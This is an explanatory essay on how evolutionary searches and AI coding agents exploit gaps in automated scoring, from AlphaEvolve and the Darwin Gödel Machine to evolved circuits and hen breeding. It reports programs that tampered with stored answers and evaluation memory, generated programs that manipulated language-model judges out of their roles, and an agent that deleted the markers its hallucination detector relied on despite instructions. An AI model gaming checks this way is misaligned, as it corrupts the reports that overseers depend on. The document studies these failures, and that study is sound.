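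Approximation often caused trouble. Suppose a function has to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator tests it at only 1,000 points. A function that dips below zero between those points will pass, and if the dips improve the score, the search will favour functions that have them. The mathematicians report that AlphaEvolve exploited approximations of this kind.

They avoided a similar problem in their search for a "three-dimensional sofa", the largest object that can move through a corridor with two turns in different planes. AlphaEvolve proposed a path, and the evaluator removed every part of the object that would hit a wall along the way. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over the thousands of cuts, so they represented the object as a cloud of points and checked rigorously which points stayed inside the corridor. This proved that the volume was at least 1.81, and their best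 estimate was 1.84. Earlier candidates had estimated volumes of about 1.74 and 1.77. An evaluator that can only underestimate may miss some good candidates, but it won't report a false record.

In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, Bérczi (2026) describes another safeguard from his work with AlphaEvolve. In his problems, the names of the points in a graph or the symbols in a table don't affect the mathematics, but a program might still score well by relying on them. His evaluators therefore shuffled the names several times and used the worst or nearly the worst result as the score. He calls the evaluator "immutable mathematics" because changing it changes the meaning of the experiment, though he often changed it between runs. He ran about ten experiments per problem and found that several short runs worked better than one long one because he could close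 loopholes as they appeared.

The four mathematicians had the least success when they put cheap language models inside the evaluator. In one logic puzzle, three such models played guards who lie or tell the truth according to fixed rules, and a candidate program could ask two questions before opening a door to win a prize of up to $110. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that logically guaranteed the top prize, but it earned only $83 on average because the models often misunderstood its complicated questions. Later candidates first reworded the questions and then manipulated the models into abandoning their roles, which raised the average to $110, so an exploit scored higher than a correct solution.

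### Programs that tampered with their own scores

Even an evaluator with the right mathematics has to run code that a language model wrote, and that code can interfere with the scoring. Novikov told Dharna and colleagues that he had seen many cases of this. Some programs changed data that the scoring code relied on, and others returned the wrong kind of output, which the scoring code mishandled. In one case, FunSearch produced a program that altered the stored correct answer used to check its output. Novikov suspects that searches over executable code are more prone to exploits than searches over simpler objects, because code can interfere with the environment it runs in in so many ways.

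*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians using AlphaEvolve through more than 2,300 experiments over three months and describes such exploits as a frequent kind of failure. One user found that a program had created a new type of list and redefined what its length meant. Another said that when a search seemed to be doing well, it was often cheating. Google DeepMind had added an AI reviewer that looks for known exploits before a run starts. It caught common ones, but new ones still appeared during runs, so users typically started with a short run, watched it and restarted with a corrected evaluator.

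None of this casts doubt on the 512-point cap set, because anyone can check the list of points with a separate program that never runs the evolved code. This is a great advantage of searching for an object that people can inspect on its own. The same assurance is harder to get when the product is the program itself, as with code that has to work on inputs nobody has tested.

### What Google asks of a score

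Google sells access to AlphaEvolve. Google Cloud's instructions to customers, *Quantify the optimization target*, say that a program must score every candidate without human help. The score should rise whenever a solution gets better, and the same candidate should always get the same score.

The guide also recommends giving any wrong answer a failing score, however fast or efficient it is, and calls this the main defence against exploits. Suppose instead that the score is the share of tests a program passes plus its speed relative to the original. A correct program that runs 1.5 times as fast scores 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. A program that fails one of five tests but runs twice as fast scores 0.8 + 2 = 2.8, so the broken program ranks higher in the search.

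Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* seems to conflict with this. It recommends partial credit, so that a program that passes four of five tests scores 0.8, and penalties that grow with the size of the violation instead of a plain pass or fail. The two approaches can be combined if no incorrect program can outrank a correct one. In the example above, an incorrect program could score the share of tests it passes minus 1, and a correct one could score its speed. The program that fails one test then gets −0.2, one that fails them all gets −1, and the correct program gets 1.5. These scores still rank failures by how close they are to working, but extra speed can't make up for a wrong answer.

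Many customers have goals that no formula captures. For them, Google Cloud advises against using a language model with a marking guide to score results during the search, because this is slow and noisy and the search quickly finds ways to exploit it. Google Cloud instead suggests conjoint analysis, a statistical method in which an expert picks the better result from each of several pairs. A logistic regression, a standard model for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, is then fitted to those choices, and its predictions become the score.

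Suppose the candidates are programs that draw up school timetables, and the regression's two features are the number of free periods between lessons and the number of late finishes. The regression might give a timetable −0.7 points for each free period and −0.4 for each late finish. If one timetable has two fewer free periods than another and they are otherwise the same, it scores 1.4 points higher, and the model predicts that the expert will prefer it with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4)), or about 80%. AlphaEvolve can then score millions of timetables without asking the expert again.

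The formula is now a proxy for the expert's judgment. The expert looked at whole timetables, but the formula contains only the two features. If all the timetables in the expert's pairs had lunch around noon, the regression could not show that the time of lunch matters. If the search then finds a timetable that removes a free period by moving lunch to 9 a.m., it will favor that timetable, although the expert would reject it at once.

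Google Cloud says that this method turns a subjective judgment into a deterministic score. Such a score is consistent but not necessarily accurate. A fixed formula makes the same mistake about the same timetable every time, which the search can exploit, whereas a noisy judge's mistakes vary, and averaging several opinions can cancel some of them out. The guide says that many customers use a method that takes few resources to drive the search and one that takes more to confirm the winners. For timetables, the second method would mean showing the winners to the expert and, if the expert dislikes them, adding those choices to the data and fitting the model again.

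### Does AI advance fastest where answers are cheap to check?

The AI researcher Jason Wei argued in his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. He counts a task as easy to verify if people agree on what a good solution is, and if checking is fast, works on many solutions at once, has little noise and gives graded scores. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued similarly later that year that AI automates what people can verify, whereas traditional software automates what they can specify.

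The cap set problem meets all of Wei's conditions, and he uses AlphaEvolve as an example. AlphaEvolve's other applications also fit. In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues listed uses that include a model for power grids that now finds workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%, and a change to Google's Spanner database that reduced unnecessary writing of data by 20%. These successes are weak evidence for the law, because AlphaEvolve can only run on tasks that have an automatic score, and a company's list of its own successes leaves out the failures.

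A better test compares two sides of the same problem. A 512-point cap set proves that the maximum in eight dimensions is at least 512. Proving an upper bound on that maximum requires ruling out every larger set. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* says that for many of its 67 problems, AlphaEvolve could work on only one of the two sides, because it looks for examples and doesn't prove statements about all possible examples. This supports the law, but Lean can check a finished formal proof with little computation, so the harder side mainly lacks a graded score for unfinished proofs.

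The study also shows that easy scoring does not guarantee success, since AlphaEvolve fell short on eight problems even though it could score its attempts. The mathematicians found that it sometimes struggled when the score did not improve smoothly, and they think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new ideas. In one search for small sets with a certain geometric property, AlphaEvolve did much better as soon as they told it that a smaller set was possible, without saying how to build it. The hint did not make attempts easier to score, so the improvement must have come from how the language model used it.

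AI has also helped in cases where checking was slow. Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at UCLA, used ChatGPT to prove that a well-known optimisation method from 1983 always converges, a question that had been open for 42 years. Quanta Magazine reports that ChatGPT kept giving him incorrect proofs with some useful steps, and that he checked each attempt himself and fed the correct parts back. He proved a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later. Wei's law is plausible as a general tendency, particularly for training, where a model may need millions of checked answers, but it is a less reliable guide to where a person working with AI can make progress.

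### Evolution against independent sampling

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve combine a language model, an evaluator and an evolutionary loop, so their successes alone don't show how much the loop contributes. Researchers can test this by replacing the loop with independent sampling, or best-of-n, while keeping the same model and evaluator. They often compare the two methods using equal numbers of programs. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is unfair to sampling. Evolutionary prompts are longer because they include earlier programs, so each evolved program uses about six times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes) as a sampled one.

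They compared three evolutionary systems with independent sampling on five tasks and gave both sides the same number of tokens. Each system ran 40 times on each task, for 200 steps per run, mostly with a small OpenAI model. The last column below is the best score from evolution divided by the best score from sampling, so 1.00 means a tie.

| Task | Tokens per evolved program, relative to one sample | Evolution ÷ sampling, across the three systems |
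|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem (place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible) | 6.0 | 1.23 to 1.28 |
| Packing circles in a square | 4.6 | 1.01 to 1.04 |
| Broadcasting data cheaply | 5.8 | 0.99 to 1.05 |
| Scheduling transactions | 7.2 | 1.02 to 1.04 |
| Serving language models | 4.8 | 1.00 |

Evolution had a clear advantage only on the Heilbronn problem, where Oved and colleagues think editing a good program keeps improving it for a long time. On the other four tasks, a fresh attempt was almost as good and much cheaper.

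These figures probably understate what evolution can do. The researchers had a limited number of samples, so they compared the methods over only about a fifth of the evolutionary data. By the end of that range, scores from sampling had nearly stopped improving, while those from evolution were still rising. The results also depend on the language model, as a test with a third model showed. A ratio of 1.04 may also matter more than it seems, since many of AlphaEvolve's mathematical records beat the old ones by a smaller ratio.

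Closing one gap in the evaluator changed the result far more than switching from sampling to evolution did on any task. On the transaction task, one evolutionary system at first appeared to beat sampling by a factor of 5.06, but its winning program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the scoring code had accepted this. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled all 300, the factor fell to 1.02.

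The loop also spread the exploit. In the worst run on the transaction task, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score it produced.

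## Evolved circuits, digital organisms and code: tests with gaps

Engineers can often state a goal in one sentence and still write a test that checks only part of it. An oscillator, for example, should produce a steady signal at a given frequency, but engineers can only measure it for a limited time, in one room and with particular equipment. A circuit may pass for reasons that hold only under those conditions.

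### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for such an oscillator. Engineers normally set an oscillator's frequency with a resistor and a capacitor, a component that stores charge. Large capacitors are hard to build into a chip, so Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator without any.

He used a board with ten transistors and a grid of electronic switches that a computer could open and close. Each candidate was a pattern of switch settings. The computer could set up a candidate on the board in under a millisecond, so every score came from a real circuit, not a simulation. The target was a steady signal at 25 kHz, or 25,000 cycles per second.

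In preliminary experiments, Layzell rewarded only oscillation, and the search failed because a network of transistors almost never oscillates by chance. He therefore gave partial credit for the strength of the output, even if the output was just noise. For any signal above 60 Hz, the final score was

score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (25,000 − |25,000 − f|)

where a is the average amplitude (strength) of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequency readings, and k is a constant. The score therefore had three parts: amplitude, steadiness and closeness to 25 kHz. At or below 60 Hz, only the amplitude counted, so that the hum of the British mains supply at 50 Hz would not pass for oscillation. The computer took 20 readings at intervals of 100 microseconds, which means that it observed each circuit for 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target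 frequency.

Half of the 20 runs succeeded, producing circuits that oscillated within 1% of 25 kHz at an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were only 10 to 50 millivolts and changed frequency rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory instead of oscillating, with the metal tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial.

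The amplitude term gave these circuits partial credit because it rewarded any amplifier, whatever it amplified. But amplitude alone could not produce a high score. The measuring equipment converted 25 kHz to 3 volts, so if amplitude is also counted in volts, a steady 25 kHz oscillator with an amplitude of 0.1 scores 0.1 + 3 = 3.1. A circuit that amplifies shapeless noise to 0.03 volts scores only 0.03. If it amplifies a radio signal instead, and its readings average 24 kHz and range from 22.5 to 25 kHz during the 2-millisecond measurement, it scores 0.03 + 0.9 × 2.88, or about 2.6. Because the measurement was so short, some amplifiers could get most of the marks for frequency and steadiness.

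Layzell had excluded one outside signal, the mains hum, because he expected it. A longer measurement would probably have exposed the radio circuits because their frequency was unstable, but it would not have excluded a signal from a steadier transmitter.

The real oscillators also depended on their surroundings and on their particular transistors. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Some circuits stopped oscillating when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had stopped working without the oscilloscope because it had become part of their wiring. All of these circuits met the stated goal where Layzell tested them, but a manufacturer needs an oscillator that also works elsewhere and with other parts.

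Bird and Layzell were more interested in the radio as a discovery. They knew of only one earlier device that had developed a new kind of sensor without a designer specifying it, an electrochemical "ear" that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. They argue that tighter constraints would make evolved circuits easier to understand but would also rule out inventions like the radio. This is a good reason to keep the constraints loose in an experiment about how sensors evolve, but not in a search for a usable oscillator.

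### Organisms that stopped replicating when tested

A test can also select for candidates that behave differently during the test. Lehman and colleagues describe how this happened to Charles Ofria, who was studying digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves. To study how populations cope with harmful mutations, he had to stop them from getting faster at replicating. His system paused after every mutation, measured the mutant's replication speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

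Replication rates stayed constant at first and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment gave the organisms the same inputs every time. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and replicated quickly everywhere else. This required no intention to deceive, because the test deleted only the fast mutants it could detect and so selected for mutants that replicated quickly only outside the test.

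Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because some organisms evolved to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Repeating the test ten times would have cut that chance to about 1 in 1,000. An organism that performed the tasks 5% of the time would still have had a 60% chance of passing all ten tests, though it would also have gained less speed.

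His final fix was to track replication rates along each line of descent and delete, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. This worked because he no longer relied on a brief trial in a separate environment to predict how an organism would replicate later.

### Repairs that repaired nothing

GenProg is an evolutionary system that repairs faulty software. A programmer writes tests for the correct behaviour, and GenProg scores each candidate repair by the number of tests it passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

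A correct sorting program must return the same numbers it received, in order. The tests checked only that the output was in order, probably because no human programmer would try to fix a sorting program by having it return nothing. Lehman and colleagues say that people write such tests with human coders in mind.

In another GenProg experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which the researchers had stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate perfect marks. In a third experiment, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none. Lehman and colleagues report that in all these cases, the researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour.

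### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that evolves kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics chip. The system, described in *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), starts from an operation in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. Language models translate the operation into a kernel and revise it until its output matches PyTorch's within a small tolerance. In the evolutionary stage, the system shows the models up to five correct kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest, and asks for four new ones. It then checks each new kernel against PyTorch and times it.

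The design therefore had a hard gate for correctness, like the one Google recommends to AlphaEvolve's customers. Lange and colleagues ran the system on the 250 tasks in the KernelBench benchmark, and it found a kernel at least as fast as PyTorch's own on 186 of them. The median kernel was 1.52 times as fast as PyTorch's on those 186 tasks and 1.34 times as fast on all 250. The researchers reported kernels at least 50 times as fast for a few operations, and the company advertised speed-ups of 10 to 100 times.

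The largest claims were discredited within days. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reported on 24 February that an outside user had examined some of the kernels and found that the system had cheated the evaluation. In a statement quoted by the technology site Hackster in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. *KernelBench v0.1*, by the benchmark's developers at Stanford Scaling Intelligence, describes a common exploit of this general type, in which a kernel does no computation but the evaluator reads its answer from reused memory.

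A gap in the correctness check is particularly harmful when kernels are scored on speed. The chip limits how fast a correct kernel can run, but a kernel that skips the work can exceed that limit, so kernels that exploit the gap rise to the top of the ranking. The headline speed-up of 50 times over a heavily used library was therefore also a reason for suspicion.

Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, later said that, based on preliminary results, the true improvement was "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to a Nikkei Asia report summarised in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That would make the kernels 1.1 to 2 times as fast. The original median lies within this range, so the correction mostly affects the extreme results, but the kernels behind the median may also have been flawed.

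In September 2025, Sakana followed up with a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench. The accompanying paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), includes examples of kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. *Kevin* (2025) reports frequent exploits by another system, a language model trained to write kernels, such as copying the PyTorch code instead of writing a kernel. The model's developers added strict rules to block them.

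Sakana had released an archive of about 30,000 kernels, which later researchers had to screen before using. For a comparison on 59 problems, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reviewed the code of the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct for each problem. If the kernel gamed the test or only called PyTorch, the researchers rejected it and reviewed the next fastest, until they found an acceptable one or ran out.

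### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves programs that write code, including the code of their own successors. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with a test on coding tasks.

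Each candidate is a coding agent made up of a language model and the Python code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The model stays the same, and only the code evolves. The search starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, it picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at the benchmark, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The resulting agent then takes the benchmark and joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

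In 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.0% to 38.0% on 50 tasks from Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The new features included a tool for editing part of a file without overwriting the rest and a procedure that made several attempts at a task and chose the best.

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent, so its gain fell from 24 points to 16.5. Some drop is normal when the best agent is picked by a noisy score. The SWE-bench result may also be slightly too high, because it comes from a subset of tasks that the search had used to pick agents.

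Zhang and colleagues also tested the evolved agents on problems that had played no part in their selection. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. The agent evolved on Polyglot showed a much smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the starting agent's 20.0%. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench and the starting agent 19.0%. These checks are good evidence that the search found useful tools and did not just exploit quirks of one benchmark.

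The researchers also wanted agents that are good at improving themselves, and they used the SWE-bench score as a proxy for that ability. They argue that an agent improves itself by editing its own code, so a better coder should also be better at self-improvement. They call this a key assumption.

One of their experiments supports it. Progress soon slowed when the original agent made all the modifications, but continued when the evolved agents modified themselves. But an agent could be good at fixing bugs that someone else has described and poor at deciding which new feature would be most useful. The score was also an imperfect guide to which agents would have good descendants. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

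*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring the productivity of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. That productivity is closer to the ability the researchers want, but it takes longer to measure because the descendants have to exist first.

### An agent that removed the evidence

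Zhang and colleagues also used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce one kind of hallucination. When the input was very long, the language model sometimes falsely wrote that it had run a tool, and made up the output. For example, it might report that all the tests had passed when it had not run any.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code insert special markers whenever the agent actually used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn up to 2 points per task for using its tools and not imitating tool calls, and its final score was the average over three tasks.

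In a run of 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 through real improvements, such as removing tool reports from the text when the tool had not run. Another reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the markers that the detector relied on, although its instructions said not to change them. The model could still invent tool results, but the detector could no longer recognise them. Selection by score would have favoured this agent over the one that had partly solved the problem.

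The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents because exploits were more frequent when the agents could see it. Some exploits continued anyway, because the detector relied on records that the agents could alter.

### What a SWE-bench score measures

SWE-bench is itself a proxy for the ability to write software. Its makers collected problems that programmers had reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. An AI system receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and its solution counts as correct if it passes tests that the system has not seen. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that OpenAI created in 2024 by having software engineers remove unsuitable ones.

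OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of these problems, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%).

| Flaw | Share of the 138 audited problems |
|---|---|
| Tests that require details the description doesn't mention, so they reject other correct solutions | 35.5% |
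| Tests that check for extra features the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests required a specific function name that the description never gave, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

These flaws mostly make good solutions fail, which is the opposite error to an exploit. They also limit how high an honest score can go. If all 82 problems were impossible without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published result at the time was 80.9%. The 138 problems are not a random sample, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI did not report on the other 362.

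In the audit, OpenAI also tested whether three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had been trained on the benchmark's tasks. Each could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks, so this material must have been in its training data. A model that can reproduce the original fix may also be able to supply the name of the missing function, and so pass a test that a better programmer would fail. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data. Epoch AI's independent review page, *SWE-bench Verified*, also rates the benchmark "Flawed".

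The audit weakens claims about the best models more than it weakens the Darwin Gödel Machine's results. The starting and evolved agents used the same language model, so memorized training data alone is unlikely to explain the rise from 20% to 50%. A score of 50% was also well below the level at which impossible problems become the main obstacle. But the audit shows that a longer run or a stronger model would eventually have reached scores where further gains meant little.

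### Patching the test

The usual response to an exploit is to patch the test and run the search again. This worked for GenProg, and for Ofria after two attempts. But in other experiments, each patch led to a new exploit. In one, Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by the part of the body that had started lowest, and some creatures evolved into long, top-heavy poles that toppled over and swung their feet into the air.

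William Punch and a group of physicists used evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next results broke another law of physics, and they ended the collaboration.

Sorting has a short, complete definition, so tests that check both the order and the contents of the list leave little to patch. The carbon model was an approximation that worked for the arrangements physicists normally study. Outside that range it could be wrong in many ways, and each patch corrected only one of them. Patching is therefore more likely to close all the gaps when people can write down the whole requirement, or when they replace the indirect test with a measurement of what they care about, as Ofria did.

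Even if a test has a finite number of gaps, a search that finds none may just have been too small. Suppose a test has three gaps, which 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million candidates would exploit. The arithmetic used for a single rare exploit gives the chance that a search finds each gap:

| Candidates in the search | Gap A (1 in 100) | Gap B (1 in 10,000) | Gap C (1 in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|
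| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A team that runs 1,000 candidates will find gap A and patch it. Its next run of the same size will have about a 90% chance of producing no exploits, so the team may decide that the test is now sound. If it then runs 100,000 candidates, it will almost certainly find gap B.

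A better source of candidates has a similar effect without a larger search, because each candidate is more likely to exploit a gap in the test. An exploit that needs several coordinated changes to a program might almost never arise from random mutation, but a language model that can read code and guess how the scoring works may write it within a few attempts. The agent that removed the markers needed only two modifications. Dharna and colleagues collected more recent cases and argue that modern AI models have not resolved such failures and can make them worse. A test that people have patched over years of weaker searches may therefore fail quickly against a stronger search.

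Keeping a scoring program's answers and records out of the candidates' reach closes a whole class of gaps. This would have prevented the exploits involving the deleted answer files and the missing markers, but not the one involving the empty list, an ordinary output that the tests wrongly accepted.

A more drastic remedy is to replace the test. After its audit, OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict, as before, but others checked so little that incomplete solutions could pass. Tightening every test would therefore make the strict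 ones worse.

OpenAI says that AI models now make such flaws easier to find, so stronger AI also helps the people who patch the tests. In this audit, AI agents examined the tasks that an automated filter had flagged, and a researcher made the final judgment. Teams of software engineers reviewed the same tasks separately. The researcher working with AI agents judged 200 tasks to be broken, and the engineers judged 249 to be broken. The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete solutions pass, the gaps that a search is most likely to exploit. The engineers named this as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the researcher working with AI agents did so in only 4.1%.

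## Hens and proteins: when measurement is partial or expensive

People bred animals selectively for thousands of years before anyone ran an evolutionary search on a computer. The candidates are the animals in the flock, and the evaluator may be a scale or a count of eggs. A scale has no loophole to patch, but it measures one trait of one animal, and breeding changes its other traits too. Protein engineers, by contrast, can often measure the property they want, but only for a tiny fraction of the candidates.

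### The breeder's equation

Breeders predict the gain from one generation of selection with a short formula:

R = h² × S

S is the selection differential, the amount by which the chosen parents exceed the flock's average. R is the response, the amount by which their offspring exceed the same average. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variance that comes from genetic effects parents pass on. It is the same fraction as in the U = V + E model, where V is an animal's inherited merit and E is everything else, including diet and luck.

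Suppose chickens weigh 2,000 g on average at six weeks, with a standard deviation of 200 g and a heritability of 0.25. A breeder who keeps the heaviest fifth gets parents that average 280 g above the flock. The next generation will be 0.25 × 280 = 70 g heavier.

Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014) give a more general form in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*: response = selection intensity × accuracy × genetic standard deviation. The intensity, i, is S in standard deviations, here 1.4. Accuracy is the correlation between the score and the animal's genetic merit. When the score is the animal's own weight, accuracy is h, or 0.5. The genetic standard deviation is 0.5 × 200 = 100 g, so the response is again 70 g.

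Selection also changes traits that nobody measures, if they share genes with the measured one. The standard formula for this correlated response is

CR = i × h_X × h_Y × r × σ_Y

where X is the measured trait and Y the unmeasured one, h_X and h_Y are the square roots of their heritabilities, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of Y in the flock. The genetic correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and is negative if genes that raise X tend to lower Y.

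Let Y be leg strength, with an average of 100 points, a standard deviation of 10, a heritability of 0.36 and a genetic correlation with weight of −0.3. Each generation then changes leg strength by 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × (−0.3) × 10 = −1.26 points. After ten generations at these rates, the chickens are 700 g heavier and their legs are 12.6 points weaker.

Gentler selection would slow this decline, but the flock would still lose 1.8 points of leg strength for every 100 g it gained, because both responses are proportional to the selection intensity i. This harm begins in the first generation and is small enough in each generation to miss, whereas a rare exploit does no harm until a search happens to find it.

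### What a hen does to her neighbours

Laying hens in shared cages peck one another, sometimes to death. Many farmers trim the birds' beaks and dim the lights to limit the damage. A hen's own egg count leaves out what she does to her neighbours, so Ellen and colleagues use a model that includes it. In a cage of n hens, each hen's record depends on her own genes, the genes of the n − 1 others, and effects that aren't inherited. The total effect of one hen's genes on the flock is

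total breeding value = A_D + (n − 1) × A_S

where A_D is the effect of her genes on her own record and A_S is their effect on the record of each cage-mate.

Suppose that a hen in a cage of 12 has genes that add 10 eggs a year to her own output and reduce each neighbour's output by 2. Her record looks good, but her net effect on the cage's output is 10 − 11 × 2 = −12 eggs a year. If breeders select on individual records until every hen has these genes, each hen gains 10 eggs a year from her own genes and loses 22 because of her neighbours' genes.

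Individual selection doesn't always fail in this way. When cage-mates are unrelated, the direction of the response depends on the sign of

σ²_D + (n − 1) × σ_DS

where σ²_D is the variance of the direct effects and σ_DS is the covariance between direct and social effects. If good layers are no worse as neighbours than other hens, the covariance is zero and selecting the best layers works. If good layers tend to harm their neighbours, the covariance is negative, and a large enough negative value reverses the response. Ellen and colleagues mention an experiment with *Tribolium*, a genus of beetles, in which individual selection for a larger population produced a smaller one in the next generation.

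### Selecting whole cages

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* describes an experiment that began in 1982 with White Leghorns, a breed of laying hen. William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, housed each sire family (the offspring of one father) in a shared cage and selected or rejected the family as a group. The birds kept their full beaks.

| Shared cages, over one year | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
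|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average survival | 169 days | 348 days |
| Eggs per day from each living hen | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed at the start | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. Survival roughly doubled, while the laying rate rose by about 31%. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation.

That is faster than the breeder's equation normally allows. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, report that the response in the hen experiment was at first larger than the selection differential, as if heritability were above 1. They suggest that social effects were the reason. A hen's genes affect every bird in her cage, so the inherited differences that selection can use may be larger than the differences between individual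 records.

Muir kept an unselected control line in single-bird cages, where 9.1% of hens died in generation 6. By then, the death rate in the selected line's shared cages had fallen to about the same level. But without unselected hens in shared cages, it is hard to rule out that better conditions caused part of the fall.

A later comparison kept three lines of hens in the same 12-bird cages, with intact beaks and full light. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) gives the share of each line that had died by 58 weeks of age.

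| Line | Selection history | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Group-selected | Whole families in shared cages | 20% |
| Control | None | 54% |
| Commercial | Productivity in single-bird cages, for about 20 years | 89% |

In single-bird cages, the commercial hens laid the most eggs and the control hens the fewest. In 12-bird cages, the group-selected hens laid the most. A breeder who tested birds only in single cages would have picked the commercial line, which did worst in the group housing that farmers use.

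The difference between 20% and 54% is good evidence for group selection, because the selected line came from the control line. The difference between 54% and 89% is weaker evidence that individual selection made hens more dangerous. Muir and colleagues describe the control and commercial lines as two samples of the same commercial stock, taken 20 years apart. But in *Selection and beak-trimming effects on behavior, cannibalism, and short-term production traits* (1991), Kuo, Craig and Muir trace the control line to a different population, the North Central Randombred. If that is right, some of the gap between the control and commercial lines may have existed before the 20 years of selection.

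Observations of behaviour fit the death rates. Craig and Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, found the fewest aggressive acts in shared cages among the group-selected hens and the most among the commercial ones. In contests between pairs of birds, however, the selected hens were no less aggressive than the control hens, and the selected males were more aggressive than the control males. Selecting for survival and egg production in hens' cages did not make the birds less aggressive in every setting.

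A popular account by ProSocial World (2016) says that the most productive hen in each cage was the biggest bully, and that breeding from such hens produced a hyper-aggressive strain. But the commercial line in the published comparison was selected from hens that lived alone, where a hen can't raise her egg count by bullying. If 20 years of selection did make that line more aggressive, the likely cause was a genetic correlation, as with the chickens' legs.

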